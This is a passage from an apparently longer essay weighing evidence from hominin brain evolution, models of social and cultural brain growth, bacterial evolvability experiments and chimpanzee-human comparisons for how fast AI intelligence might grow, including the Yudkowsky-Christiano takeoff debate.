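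The human brain uses about 20 percent of the body's energy, which the body could otherwise use for, say, the immune system. If a little more energy for the immune system led to more surviving offspring than the same energy did in the brain, selection would favour smaller brains and stronger immune systems until extra energy had the same effect on surviving offspring in either place.

Suppose a mutation then improves the brain's algorithms, so that it does the same work with 19 percent of the body's energy. If additional thinking has little value, the brain should shrink, leaving more energy for the rest of the body. Yudkowsky compares this to a household whose rooms are already bright enough, which spends less on lighting when it buys efficient bulbs. But if additional thinking is valuable, each unit of brain tissue now gives more benefit for the energy it uses, and the brain should grow.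 Economists call this the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently leads people to use more of it.

Yudkowsky concludes from the growth of hominin brains that better algorithms made additional brain tissue more valuable. He also concludes that neither the gains in thinking from more brain tissue nor the gains in offspring from more thinking diminished sharply.

A simple model shows what "sharply" means here. Let *n* be the amount of brain tissue and *a* the amount of thinking per unit of tissue, so that total thinking is *an*. Suppose each unit of tissue reduces fitness by the same amount. Selection then favours the *n* at which the fitness gained from thinking exceeds the fitness lost to tissue by the most.

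- If the benefit grows with the square root of *an*, the favoured *n* is proportional to *a*. Doubling the efficiency of the algorithms doubles the size of the brain.
- If the benefit grows with the logarithm of *an*, the favoured *n* does not depend on *a*, and better algorithms leave brain size unchanged.
- If the benefit approaches a ceiling, with the shortfall proportional to 1/(*an*), doubling the efficiency shrinks the brain by 29 percent.

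If better algorithms caused brains to grow, returns to intelligence must have been better than logarithmic, but they could still have diminished considerably. With square-root returns, for example, a brain has to do four times as much thinking to double the benefit.

### Objections to the argument

Brain size is a poor measure of intelligence. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* reports that *Homo floresiensis* had a brain about as large as a chimpanzee's but made sophisticated tools. The first stone tools are more than about 2.8 million years old, and Tattersall and colleagues note that brain size did not increase when these tools appeared. *Neuro-hormonal Regulation Is a Better Indicator of Human Cognitive Abilities* points to the last 10,000 years, when technology advanced while brains became smaller.

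Yudkowsky largely agrees. He thinks that most of the difference between chimpanzees and humans lies in the algorithms, because selection can enlarge an organ quickly and would have produced humans much sooner if size had been enough. The objection does not undermine his energy argument, which relies on how much energy brain tissue uses and does not require brain size to measure intelligence. It is a bigger problem for his argument from time. He compares the step to *Homo erectus* with the step to *Homo sapiens* using tools, campfires and the shape of the throat, which matters for speech, and judges that progress looks steady or slightly accelerating. No one has a scale for checking this, and Chalmers's point that a growth curve depends on the choice of scale applies here too.

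Growth in brain size might also be a by-product of selection for something else. González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, built a mathematical model that reproduces the brain and body sizes of seven hominin species without direct selection for larger brains. In the model, brains grow because their size is genetically correlated with the development of ovarian follicles. If brains grew this way, their growth would not show that a larger brain's benefits outweighed its drawbacks. The model shows only that brains could have grown this way, but Yudkowsky's inference depends on the assumption that they did not.

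Selection on brains also probably became stronger as hominins competed more with their wits and less with their bodies. Yudkowsky considers the possibility that brains came under a thousand times more selection after *Homo erectus* than before. Equal periods would then contain vastly different amounts of selection, so progress that looks steady over time could involve steeply falling returns per unit of selection.

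He replies that even under stronger selection, mutations that provide almost no benefit rarely reach fixation. If the benefit of each new mutation had fallen sharply, brains would hardly have evolved.

This sets a minimum for a mutation's reproductive advantage, but not for the intelligence it adds. The selection coefficient is roughly the gain in intelligence multiplied by the reproductive advantage each unit of intelligence brings. If rivalry made that advantage ten times larger, a mutation could add a tenth as much intelligence and spread just as well. Yudkowsky acknowledges this in the case of runaway sexual selection, whose outsized rewards for small gains in intelligence would not carry over to an AI. He thinks finding diminishing returns this way takes a "baroque" reading of the evidence. But nobody has measured how much intelligence improved reproduction at different stages of hominin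 history, so the size of the correction is hard to estimate.

Du and colleagues calculated that brains usually grew more slowly than ordinary selection could have made them grow, so their increase in volume does not require an extraordinary rise in selection. We cannot infer from this how strongly selection favoured better algorithms, because skull volume does not measure them.

Physical limits could distort the evidence in either direction. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, so brains may have stopped growing even though larger ones would have been useful. Yudkowsky doubts that this limit was very tight, because some people have unusually large heads and their mothers survived giving birth to them. Neanderthals may also have had larger brains than people today. He infers that selection for larger brains has not been strong in recent evolutionary history.

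Easier access to energy would have had the opposite effect. DeSilva, Traniello and colleagues mention better diets, cooking and food sharing as possible reasons why hominins could support larger brains. In the model above, halving the burden of brain tissue doubles brain size under logarithmic returns, even if the algorithms do not improve. Brain growth alone therefore cannot rule out logarithmic returns. Yudkowsky can still argue that a brain four times as large must have produced benefits that justified its energy use, so returns had not vanished.

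Finally, the most impressive gains all come from one group of close relatives. Tattersall and colleagues find that brains grew independently in at least three lineages of *Homo*, but these lineages had inherited much the same brain. *The Energy Dissipation Model of the Evolutionary Imperative* describes increases in relative brain size in more distantly related animals, namely parrots, crows and whales, some 20 million years earlier. These cases confirm that selection can improve brains, but because none of these animals reached human-level intelligence, they don't show what the returns are at higher levels.

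Yudkowsky argues that humans' lead over other species is evidence against steeply diminishing returns to intelligence. If returns fell steeply, slower lineages should nearly have caught up with the leader, much as many species are poisonous but none has a far better poison than all the rest. However, hominins had close competitors for most of their history. Neanderthals had brains about as large as those of *Homo sapiens* living at the same time, and they died out only about 40,000 years ago. The gap between humans and the next most intelligent living species exists partly because such competitors went extinct.

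### Observer selection and hard steps

Any inference from the fact that intelligence evolved on Earth also faces a selection effect. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that observers will always find that intelligence evolved on their own planet, even if it evolves on only one planet in a trillion. They therefore cannot conclude from this alone that blind evolution produces intelligence easily.

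The timing of steps in this history may not reveal how difficult each one was, as Yudkowsky illustrates with an example about lockpickers. Many lockpickers each have five hours to open five locks. Every lock takes longer than five hours on average, some of them ten hours and others a hundred. Almost all the lockpickers fail, and the few who succeed must have been lucky with every lock. On average, those few open the hundred-hour locks as quickly as the ten-hour ones.

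An example with two locks shows the reason. Lock A takes anywhere from 0 to 200 hours to open and lock B anywhere from 0 to 20, with every time in the range equally likely. The chance of opening A in 1.5 to 1.6 hours is 1 in 2,000, and the chance of opening B in 0.4 to 0.5 hours is 1 in 200, so the chance of both is 1 in 400,000. The chance that A takes 0.4 to 0.5 hours and B takes 1.5 to 1.6 is the same. Lock A is ten times harder, which makes quick success rarer but does not change how the successful lockpickers divided their time between the locks.

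A hard step in evolution is one that would usually take longer than a planet has available. On any planet that produces observers, such steps should be spread fairly evenly through its history. For example, if five hard steps are all completed within five hours, the expected time for each is 50 minutes. The origin of life, complex cells and multicellular organisms are plausible hard steps, since the last two took about a billion years each.

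The evolution of humans from apes took far less time. If five hard steps had to fit into five billion years, the chance that a particular one took five million years or less would be about 0.5 percent, and the chance that it took 50 million or less would be about 5 percent. Yudkowsky therefore considers the period from *Australopithecus* to *Homo sapiens* too short to contain a hard step, and the period from mouse-like ancestors to humans probably too short as well. Observer selection could still hide enormous difficulty in earlier steps.

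This makes the hominin record more trustworthy as evidence about returns, but the good returns it shows may be specific to one kind of brain. In slides published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Shulman considers the intelligence of octopuses, crows and elephants, whose last common ancestor resembled a flatworm. One explanation is that human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily once animals have nervous systems. Another is that this ancestor happened to have a brain that was unusually easy to extend, and that observers exist only where this happened. Later improvements would then have come quickly because of rare luck hundreds of millions of years earlier, and an AI built differently might not get the same returns.

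### Returns when a system improves itself

Even a perfect curve of hominin intelligence would measure only gains per unit of outside selection. Let *r* be the gain in intelligence per unit of effort, and suppose that *r* halves whenever intelligence doubles. Under constant outside selection, intelligence then grows with the square root of time, so progress slows. If a system's effort at improving itself instead rises in proportion to its intelligence, its intelligence grows linearly, or exponentially if *r* stays constant. Evidence that *r* did not fall sharply between apes and humans is therefore relevant to machines, provided that *r* depends on how improvable minds are and not on the method used to improve them. Skulls cannot show whether *r* meets this condition, or whether a more intelligent system puts proportionately more effective effort into its successor. They also provide no data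 on minds more capable than a human one.

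## Whether evolution can speed itself up: social rivalry and evolvable bacteria

The calculations so far assume a fixed selection pressure and a fixed supply of mutations, but Watson, Mills and colleagues (2015) point out in *Evolutionary Connectionism* that variation, selection and inheritance are not constant over evolutionary time. If intelligence became more valuable as hominins became more intelligent, the covariance term in the Price equation would grow. If mutations became more likely to be useful, the term for differences between parents and offspring would become less negative, or even positive. Researchers have explored the first possibility with models of human evolution and tested the second with experiments on bacteria.

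### Rivals who become harder to beat

When a hominin gets better at outwitting rivals, it makes life harder for them, and once their descendants have caught up, only a further gain brings an advantage. Getting better at cracking nuts has no such effect, because it does not make the nuts harder. The Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis holds that this social arms race produced the human brain. McNally, Brown and Jackson (2012), in *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence*, modelled simple neural networks playing games of cooperation and found such a loop, in which intelligent strategies created selection for still more intelligence.

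*The dynamics of Machiavellian intelligence* (Gavrilets and Vose, 2006) presents a more detailed model, in which males compete for mates in populations of 50 to 150 individuals. The males use learned strategies, which represent tricks such as deceiving a rival or forming an alliance. Individuals occasionally invent a strategy, and others can copy it. More valuable strategies tend to be more complex and so harder to learn. Genes control learning ability, which determines how easily an individual learns a strategy, and cerebral capacity, which determines how many strategies the brain can hold. Increases in either lower the chance of surviving to adulthood, because large brains use energy and make birth more dangerous. A male's strength in a contest is the total value of the strategies he knows, and males who win more contests mate more often.

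The simulations start with both traits at zero, and almost nothing happens for thousands of generations. Learning ability and capacity are useless without each other, and neither helps unless somebody nearby has a strategy to copy. A mutation that improves only one of the traits therefore reduces survival. One trait has to persist by luck long enough for the other to arise, which takes 5,000 to 25,000 generations with realistic settings.

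Gavrilets and Vose call the next phase a cognitive explosion. An increase in either trait now lets a male learn more strategies. As brains improve, more strategies stay in circulation, which makes a good brain even more useful. Both traits reach substantial levels within another 5,000 to 10,000 generations, or roughly 125,000 to 250,000 years. Capacity rises to the maximum the model allows, while learning ability settles at an intermediate level, where the gain in matings balances the loss in survival.

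The final level depends on how much the winners gain. In one set of simulations, Gavrilets and Vose varied how many females an undefeated male fertilises. When they lowered this number from 20 to 5, average capacity fell from 57.0 to 47.5 out of a possible 64, and learning ability fell from 0.36 to 0.30 out of a possible 1.

The resulting curves look much like Good's intelligence explosion but have a different cause. Mutations that raise either trait become advantageous once the explosion begins, but they don't arise any more often, and they still spread by ordinary selective sweeps. The supply of new genetic variants is also the main limit on how soon the explosion begins. Clever males influence the mutations only by changing which ones spread. The strategies become simpler during the explosion because simple ones spread faster than complex ones that would have helped their users more.

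Gavrilets and Vose present the model as a test of whether the hypothesis is plausible, and warn against applying it directly to human history. The model does not explain why only the human lineage had such an explosion. It also cannot show how large brains would have become if only their drawbacks had limited them, because capacity reached a maximum that the researchers had set.

### What an arms race costs in energy

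González-Forero and Gardner (2018), in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, built a model that includes the energy brains use. It follows females, who divide their energy at each age among the brain, reproductive tissue and the rest of the body. The brain uses energy to learn and remember skills, which bring in more energy. An individual may have to obtain food alone, with a partner, in competition with another individual, or with a partner against another pair. They took most of the figures for the energy each tissue needs from published measurements.

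The researchers searched for the mix of these challenges that best reproduced the brain and body size of modern women. The best mix had about 60 percent ecological challenges, which an individual faces alone, 30 percent cooperative ones and 10 percent competition between groups, with little or no competition between individuals. It produced an adult brain of 1.28 kilograms.

These figures measure how often an individual faces each kind of challenge, not how much each kind contributed to brain growth. In the best-fitting scenarios, only ecological challenges make brains larger. Cooperation makes them smaller, because an individual who can rely on a partner's skills saves energy by growing less brain tissue.

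Competition can start an arms race in this model, but it does not lead to stable, large brains. Large-brained rivals make energy so hard to obtain that growing a large brain is no longer an advantage. Brain size then rises and falls in cycles, or individuals evolve to reproduce early and put almost no energy into brain growth. Under some settings, competition between individuals enlarges brains, but they are larger than those of modern humans and the bodies are too small.

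This counts against an arms race over food. It is less relevant to Gavrilets and Vose's arms race, in which males compete for mates, because González-Forero and Gardner modelled only females, who could win only energy. Their model also fits the brains of adults better than those of young children.

Comparisons between living species give some support to ecological explanations of large brains. Chambers, Heldstab and O'Hara (2021), in *Why big brains?*, found consistent links between diet and brain size in primates, and some evidence for social factors. In carnivores, the size of the home range seemed to matter most. These correlations don't establish the direction of cause, since life in large groups may favour large brains, or large brains may make large groups possible.

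González-Forero's later model uses the same account of energy but follows evolution step by step, and it produces human-sized brains without direct selection for brain size. Here, a trait is under direct selection only if it affects the number of offspring by itself. Only the number of ovarian follicles does, because fertility depends only on their number and everyone has the same chance of surviving from one age to the next. But a larger brain supports more skills, skills bring in energy, and energy can support more follicles later in life, so mutations that enlarge the brain can spread by increasing late fertility. When these indirect effects are included, selection at first favours larger brains at every age. The model is therefore a weaker objection to Yudkowsky's argument from energy than it seems, since large brains in it do help their owners reproduce.

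In one case, evolution slows down in the same model. Adult brains grow from about 0.6 to 1.3 kilograms in about 300 steps, or 3.4 million years if each mutation takes 500 generations to spread. Meanwhile, the population's ability to evolve in the direction that selection favours falls towards zero. Growth stops because no heritable variation remains that would provide more follicles, even though more would still be an advantage. With a different ancestor, the same conditions can make the brain disappear.

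These results depend on many assumptions about costs and learning. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) proposes choosing between models by comparing their predictions with data on how brains and bodies grew, both over evolution and during an individual's life. This has only recently become practical, because a run of the earlier model took about three days, while a run of the new model takes about four minutes.

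### Brains that learn from other brains

Both models produce human-sized brains only if young individuals keep getting noticeably better at obtaining energy as they learn more. A child learning alone would probably run out of useful discoveries early, whereas one surrounded by skilled adults can go on learning for years. González-Forero and Gardner therefore suggest that culture, which they did not model explicitly, may have made large brains worthwhile.

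*The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018) starts from the idea that a larger brain can hold more useful knowledge. Knowledge lets a group support more people, and larger groups contain more knowledge for others to copy. This favours brains that are good at learning from others, which help knowledge accumulate over generations. The accumulated knowledge can then make the benefits of an even larger brain outweigh its drawbacks.

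The simulation begins with 50 groups of 10 individuals and runs for 200,000 generations, about as many as have passed since the human and chimpanzee lineages split. Individuals inherit a brain size, a tendency to learn from others instead of by trial and error, a tendency to learn from people other than their parent, and an ability to pick out those who know most. The risk of dying before reproducing grows with the square of brain size. For an individual with no knowledge, the risk is 1 percent at size 10, 25 percent at size 50 and 100 percent at size 100. Knowledge lowers the risk, but brain size limits how much knowledge an individual can have.

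Under most settings, the simulated species keep learning mainly by trial and error. In a narrow range of conditions, their members come to learn almost entirely from one another, and increases in brain size, group size and knowledge reinforce each other. This happens only if copying is accurate and individual learning has already produced something worth copying, so social learners benefit from ancestors who were good at learning on their own.

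Competition has a different effect in the cultural model than in Gavrilets and Vose's model, where larger rewards for the winners lead to better brains. If the most knowledgeable individuals have most of the offspring, brains in the cultural model also grow quickly at first, but soon nearly everyone is a large-brained solitary learner. Too little variation then remains for social learning to spread, and the population is more likely to die out. The cultural take-off is more likely when reproduction is more equal.

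Muthukrishna and colleagues compared their simulated species with real primates. Among simulated species that rely mainly on social learning, the correlation between brain size and group size is 0.72, compared with 0.48 to 0.61 in studies of primates. The match is worse for brain size and the length of youth, where the correlation is 0.17 in the simulation and 0.61 in primates, although the two figures measure somewhat different periods of life. These results modestly support the hypothesis. Other explanations also predict that species with larger brains live in larger groups, so the correlation does not show that the loop took place.

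The model also allows solitary animals to evolve large brains through individual learning. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* examined this prediction in octopuses and their relatives and found evidence favouring ecology over social factors.

The simulation has one kind of acceleration built in. Mutations change brain size in proportion to its current value, so larger brains change in larger steps, though increases are no more likely than decreases. The loop can also run in reverse. If copying becomes less accurate or knowledge becomes harder to get, species that depend on social learning should evolve smaller brains.

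Rivalry and culture may have worked together. *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains* notes that almost any skill could drive the cultural loop if it is mentally demanding, requires accurate copying and leads to more offspring. The social strategies in Gavrilets and Vose's model fit this description.

### Looking for recent selection in ancient DNA

If such loops operated recently, they should have left traces in human DNA. Researchers can extract DNA from skeletons of known age and see how common a variant was at different dates. The last 10,000 years cover about 400 generations, which is enough for moderate selection to have a visible effect. A variant with a 1 percent advantage needs about 220 generations, or 5,500 years, to go from 10 to 50 percent of a population. Migration can cause the same change much faster if newcomers carry different variants, so researchers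 have to separate its effects from those of selection.

Intelligence is harder to trace because thousands of variants affect it, each very slightly. Geneticists combine them into a polygenic score, which weights each variant by its association with test results or years of schooling in living people. A rise in this score over time would suggest that selection favoured the variants, but not necessarily that it favoured intelligence. A variant can predict schooling through health, personality or the parents' circumstances. It may also have spread because it had a different effect in ancient farmers, who never went to school. Scores are less accurate in populations whose ancestry differs from that of the people whose data were used to calculate the weights, as is often true of ancient populations.

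A score without these problems could show that selection favoured intelligence during a certain period. It would not settle whether evolution sped itself up, which in the arms-race and cultural models means that selection became stronger because people had become more intelligent.

### Bacteria that mutate faster

Rivalry and culture change which mutations are useful. A change in the mutations themselves would be closer to self-improvement, and researchers can look for such a change in bacteria, which go through several generations a day. Richard Lenski's experiment, the best known, began with 12 identical populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* and keeps them in constant conditions with limited food. It has run for more than 30 years and 60,000 generations, according to *Idiosyncratic Purifying Selection on Metabolic Enzymes in the Long-Term Evolution Experiment*.

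In six of the 12 populations, mutations damaged the machinery that prevents or repairs errors in DNA. *Changes in Intrinsic Antibiotic Susceptibility during a Long-Term Evolution Experiment* reports that mutation rates in these populations rose about 100-fold. A broken repair gene makes a bacterium more likely to have a descendant with a useful mutation, though the gene doesn't help the bacterium directly. Because a dividing bacterium copies its whole genome, the broken gene spreads along with the useful mutation. In animals that reproduce sexually, recombination tends to separate the two.

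The populations with high mutation rates tend to adapt faster than the others. Evolution can therefore improve its own workings, since selection gave these populations a faster supply of useful mutations. The improvement is crude, however. If a useful mutation normally occurs once in 1,000 generations, a 100-fold increase in the mutation rate produces it once in 10, but harmful mutations also become 100 times as common. Most of the fast-mutating lineages later evolved lower rates, probably because the extra mutations did more harm than good once the bacteria had made the easiest improvements.

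A lineage can also have more potential to adapt without mutating faster. In *Evolvability, observed*, Akst describes research on Lenski's bacteria in which the most successful strains were those with the greatest potential for further adaptation. They may have had this potential by luck. It is a separate question whether selection can build up evolvability, the capacity to produce useful heritable variation. Wagner (2022) writes that biologists had speculated about this for decades with little experimental evidence.

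### Selection for the ability to change

Barnett, Meister and Rainey (2025), in *Experimental evolution of evolvability*, spent three years looking for such evidence in *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, a bacterium with two forms that each create conditions favouring the other. One form makes cellulose and floats as a mat on the surface of still broth. The other makes no cellulose and can colonise the mat without helping to build it. When it grows without a mat, it uses up the oxygen in the broth, which favours mat-formers at the surface.

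The experiment had four sets of eight lineages, and each lineage had to switch back and forth between the two forms. A round started with bacteria of one form and lasted six days for mat-formers and three for the others. The researchers then looked for mutants of the opposite form and used a single colony of them to start the next round, so a new mutation had to arise each round. If no mutant appeared, the lineage went extinct and was replaced by a copy of a randomly chosen surviving lineage. Whole lineages thus competed to produce the next mutant in time, in addition to the competition among cells to grow within each culture.

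One set died out at the 48th switch. In two others, bacteria with broken repair genes took over, and mutation rates across the genome rose 300-fold and 350-fold. The remaining set's general mutation rate did not change, but one of its genes became extremely prone to a particular mutation.

The cell makes cellulose only when this gene isn't working. The copying machinery sometimes slips and duplicates a sequence of seven DNA letters near the start of the gene. Cells read genes in groups of three letters, so seven extra letters garble everything that follows and disable the gene. A second slip can remove the extra copy and repair the gene. Adding two more copies also works, because the three extra copies total 21 letters, a multiple of three.

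Each extra copy also makes further slips more likely. With one extra copy, slips in this gene were roughly 450 times as frequent as in the original bacteria, and with five, more than 10,000 times. Changes in the number of copies caused 186 of the 520 switches in this set. These changes were associated with a fall in extinctions from 26 to 10 percent per switch.

This mutable region evolved without foresight, as a side effect of mutations that met immediate needs. The lineage that eventually took over had already acquired 24 mutations in or near the gene, and each had caused a switch that was necessary at the time. Some weakened the gene's protein, and others compensated by making the cell read the gene more often, until it did so about 30 times as often as the ancestor. Heavy reading makes DNA more prone to errors, so these mutations also made the gene more likely to slip.

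In a follow-up experiment, Barnett and colleagues started 32 lineages from a bacterium with one extra copy of the sequence. They made the populations 30 times smaller and required a switch every 24 hours. Most lineages made the first switch by losing the extra copy, and all of these failed the next day. The surviving lineages descended from bacteria that had gained copies instead. After ten switches, they had eight extra copies on average and up to 16.

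Fast switching also had an unexpected benefit. When mat-formers turned into the other type through a change in the repeated sequence, 21 percent of the switches came with additional mutations, compared with 6 percent of other switches. Bacteria that switch early have more time to adapt in other ways. In one lineage, two of these mutations together raised the fitness of the mat-forming type by about 40 percent.

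Of these cases, this experiment comes closest to recursive self-improvement, because a better source of variation helped produce further improvements. Each copy makes the next more likely, so the mutation rate could in principle have kept accelerating. It did not do so in the main experiment, where every lineage that had gained copies occasionally went back to a single one. Barnett and colleagues attribute this partly to the populations being large enough to produce the necessary mutants without such extreme rates.

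*Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* credits the experiment with showing in real time, for the first time, that selection can favour genetic features that make a lineage more adaptable. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's press release, *Insights into Evolutionary Dynamics*, goes further and says the results challenge the view that evolution lacks foresight. The experiment's own paper still calls natural selection a blind process, which seems right. The bacteria had evolved a quick way to switch between two forms that had both been useful many times before, but they did not sense which form they would need next.

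The mutable region evolved in only one of the four sets, under rules the researchers enforced. All four sets would have died out early if survivors had not replaced the extinct lineages. Barnett and colleagues call the regime contrived and expect such strict selection among lineages to be uncommon in nature, except in disease-causing microbes, which must keep changing to escape the immune system and often have similar mutable regions. Nothing in the hominin record suggests that human ancestors went through dozens of rounds of extinction and replacement in which they had to meet the same two demands in turn.

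### Evolution as a form of learning

A switch between two old solutions is of little use in a new environment. Some biologists think that evolution can also learn more general patterns. Suppose an animal's left and right legs must always be equally long, but the best length varies with the terrain. If separate genes control the two sides, most mutations produce a lopsided animal. If one gene controls both, mutations make both legs longer or shorter together. A lineage with this shared gene can adapt quickly even to terrain where the best length is one that none of its ancestors had.

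*How evolution learns to generalise* (Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues, 2017) describes this possibility in terms of learning theory, the mathematical study of how a system can apply past examples to new cases. The examples are past environments. A lineage learns from them when its development, the process that turns genes into a body, changes so that some kinds of variant become more common than others. Barnett and colleagues cite computer simulations in which populations faced changing goals that recurred. Over time, the populations got better at reaching these goals because mutations more readily produced forms that had been useful before.

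The theory has an important limit because selection is short-sighted. Kouvaris and colleagues ask when a lineage will discover a deep regularity instead of a "quick fix" that works only in the present environment. The bacteria that switched by losing their extra copy had found such a fix. A regularity is also useful only while it holds. If the animals with matching legs moved to a habitat where unequal legs were better, the shared gene would hold them back.

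Learning of this kind might have made brains easier to improve. Shulman raised the possibility that octopuses, crows and elephants inherited, by luck, a kind of brain that was unusually easy to extend. Such a brain could also have arisen because earlier environments repeatedly favoured changes in the size of the nervous system, and so made those changes easy. Either way, mutation and selection would have made the changes, not the brain itself.

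### How far these loops can go

A rising reward for intelligence can speed up evolution only until the supply of mutations becomes the main limit. Suppose rivalry raises the advantage of the mutation in the earlier hominin example from 3 to 30 percent. Its chance of spreading rises from 6 to 42 percent, which cuts the average wait for an occurrence that spreads from about 3,300 generations to about 475. The mutation then spreads in about 100 generations instead of 875. But the mutation occurs only once every 200 generations on average, so no reward can make the average wait shorter than that.

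Before evolution reaches this limit, its progress can look much like an intelligence explosion. If every successful mutation adds the same amount of intelligence, and each new mutation's reproductive advantage is proportional to the intelligence already present, intelligence grows exponentially even though mutations are still random. So if hominin brains did grow faster and faster, as Püschel and colleagues found, that would not be evidence that brains improved themselves.

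Good's machine differs from these cases in that its own intelligence produces the changes. For the bacteria that had to switch every day, losing a copy of the sequence and gaining copies worked equally well on the first day, but one change preserved the ability to switch again and the other destroyed it. The bacteria had no model of their own gene or of the next day's demand, so the better change prevailed only through the deaths of most lineages. A designer who understood the gene and knew the schedule could have rejected the worse change without trying it, and could have used the same understanding to look for a better switch.

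## Chimpanzees, humans and the growth of knowledge with unchanged brains

The human and chimpanzee lineages separated only a few million years ago. The human brain is about 3.3 times as large as a chimpanzee's and has roughly three times as many neurons. Yet people have built nuclear power stations and walked on the Moon, while chimpanzees make tools from twigs and stones. Writers who expect a sudden jump in AI often cite this contrast because a modest change in the brain seems to have had an enormous effect.

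Much of the contrast between chimpanzees and humans is recent, however. The primatologist William McGrew, in *Chimpanzee material culture*, describes the technological gap between chimpanzees and human hunter-gatherers as "surprisingly narrow", at least for getting food. Chimpanzees use tools to get and process many plant and animal foods, and their communities have different tool-kits that local conditions do not fully explain. Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, separate intelligence, the cognitive capacity of an individual, from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems, for example by using technology. The brain changed a good deal between the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees and the first human hunter-gatherers, but the engineers who designed the first power stations had much the same brains as those hunter-gatherers, so nearly all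 the change between the two groups was in techne.

### Children and apes on the same tests

In 2007, Esther Herrmann and her colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology published a comparison of how 105 children aged about two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans did on the same tests. Children and chimpanzees both succeeded about two-thirds of the time on tests about the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward, judging which of two amounts was larger or using a stick to reach something. On social tests, the children succeeded about three-quarters of the time and the apes about a third. These tests included following someone's gaze, understanding a pointing gesture and copying a demonstrated way of opening a tube.

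These results support the cultural intelligence hypothesis that humans differ from other apes mainly in skills for learning from one another. But all the testers were human, so the apes had to read the gestures of another species. The children had also spent two years surrounded by language and teaching. They still had most of their development ahead of them, so equal scores at two and a half do not mean that adults of the two species reason equally well about physical objects.

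In 2012, Lewis Dean and his colleagues published an experiment on cumulative culture, which is knowledge that people pass on and add to. They gave groups of children, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys a puzzle box with three stages, which had to be solved in order and gave increasingly good rewards. After 30 hours, only one of 33 chimpanzees had reached the third stage, and no capuchin reached it in 53 hours. In five of the eight groups of children, at least two children reached it within two and a half hours. The children taught each other, copied each other and shared their rewards, which the chimpanzees and capuchins almost never did. Children who received more of this help got further.

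Chimpanzees learn from each other. Many of their traditions are simple enough for an individual to reinvent without seeing them, but not all are. In a 2024 study by Edwin van Leeuwen and his colleagues, none of 66 chimpanzees worked out how to get food from a device in three months, but 14 learned the method after the researchers trained another chimpanzee to demonstrate it. Stout and Hecht (2017) describe the existence of cumulative culture in other animals as controversial, but say all researchers agree that no other species comes close to humans in the extent and complexity of its culture.

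Stout and Hecht use the term "individual cognition" for accounts in which humans accumulate more complex cultures mainly because individuals evolved greater intelligence. According to the cultural intelligence hypothesis, the difference comes instead from specialised abilities for learning from others. The experiments favour the cultural intelligence hypothesis for young children, but they do not rule out individual cognition accounts, because copying a complicated skill also requires memory and an understanding of what each step is for.

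### A small change in design or a change of target

Yudkowsky thinks the difference between chimpanzees and humans shows that small changes in the design of a mind can have large effects. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, he calls human brains "effectively discontinuous" with chimpanzee brains because of a set of design improvements, and he guesses that each led to the next. Modelling other individuals may have improved self-modelling, which made language possible. Language may then have produced politics and stronger selection for outwitting rivals. He admits it is hard to tell which steps occurred.

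Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated what this implies for AI. Yudkowsky notes that natural selection works by adding genes and did not have time to add many, yet humans mastered metallurgy, chemistry and nuclear physics, which their ancestors had never practised. He infers that a small addition to a brain that evolved for a chimpanzee's way of life can open up many fields at once. He estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of human "brain tech" but less than 10 percent of the human effect on the world. He concludes that an AI may contain nearly all the ideas behind a later, far more powerful one and still give little warning of it.

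The comparison between 95 and 10 percent combines two changes. The hunter-gatherers of 50,000 years ago presumably had close to 100 percent of modern brain tech, yet they had much less than 10 percent of the present human effect on the world. Most of the difference in effect therefore arose after the brain had reached roughly its present form. The earlier change in brain design may have been necessary for the later growth, but its immediate effect was small.

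Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI safety, explains the leap differently. According to Issa Rice's wiki's *Changing selection pressures argument*, he first made his case in a 2018 blog post. It came as part of an argument that AI will transform the world through fast but continuous progress, in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. His reasoning about chimpanzees has four steps:

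1. Selection on chimpanzees did not mainly reward making technology, doing science or accumulating culture.
2. A design that selection has not tuned for a task may be far from the best it could be, so simple changes can improve it greatly.
3. As an animal and its environment change, a skill that used to matter little can quickly become valuable, and selection then starts to improve it.
4. AI developers try to make their systems useful the whole time, so no such neglected improvements should build up.

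Egg-laying in chickens illustrates the first three steps. Red junglefowl, the wild ancestors of domestic hens, lay about a dozen eggs a year, and commercial hens lay around 300. Farmers bred hens to lay more eggs, whereas natural selection had favoured laying more only as far as a hen could raise the chicks. A graph of eggs per year over the history of the species would show a sudden jump, but the cause would be the change in what was selected for, not a hidden threshold in the hens' biology.

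Christiano adds that a person who passes on knowledge to the next generation barely benefits from doing so. So evolution could have neglected culture even if culture would have been very valuable to the species.

Yudkowsky agrees that the curve should look somewhat different when people select for usefulness directly, since neither chimpanzees nor humans evolved to be useful in Christiano's sense. But he calls the rest of Christiano's argument an argument from ignorance. He says Christiano shows that conditions were different for evolution and then assumes that progress will be smooth, without deriving that curve from anything known about minds. In Yudkowsky's view, evolution found an addition to the chimpanzee brain that opened up many fields at once, so such additions exist, and AI developers could also come across one.

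### Why other animals have so little culture

Richard Ngo's *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020) divides Christiano's argument into two claims. The first is that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture. The second is that people will keep finding all the simple and powerful changes to their AI systems. Ngo gave the first claim a probability of 50 percent and the second 30 percent, but stressed that these were rough guesses.

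Ngo considers three explanations of why other animals have so little culture. He gives a 40 percent chance that the main reason is that culture is of little use to animals whose other mental abilities are weak. Animals that copy each other badly soon lose their knowledge. Suppose a skill passes from one individual to the next until somebody fails to copy it. If *p* is the chance of copying it correctly, the chain lasts 1/(1 − *p*) attempts on average. That is 10 attempts at 90 percent accuracy, 20 at 95 percent and 100 at 99 percent. Ngo cites research by Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland for this effect. Because of it, a steady improvement in copying can make culture suddenly worthwhile.

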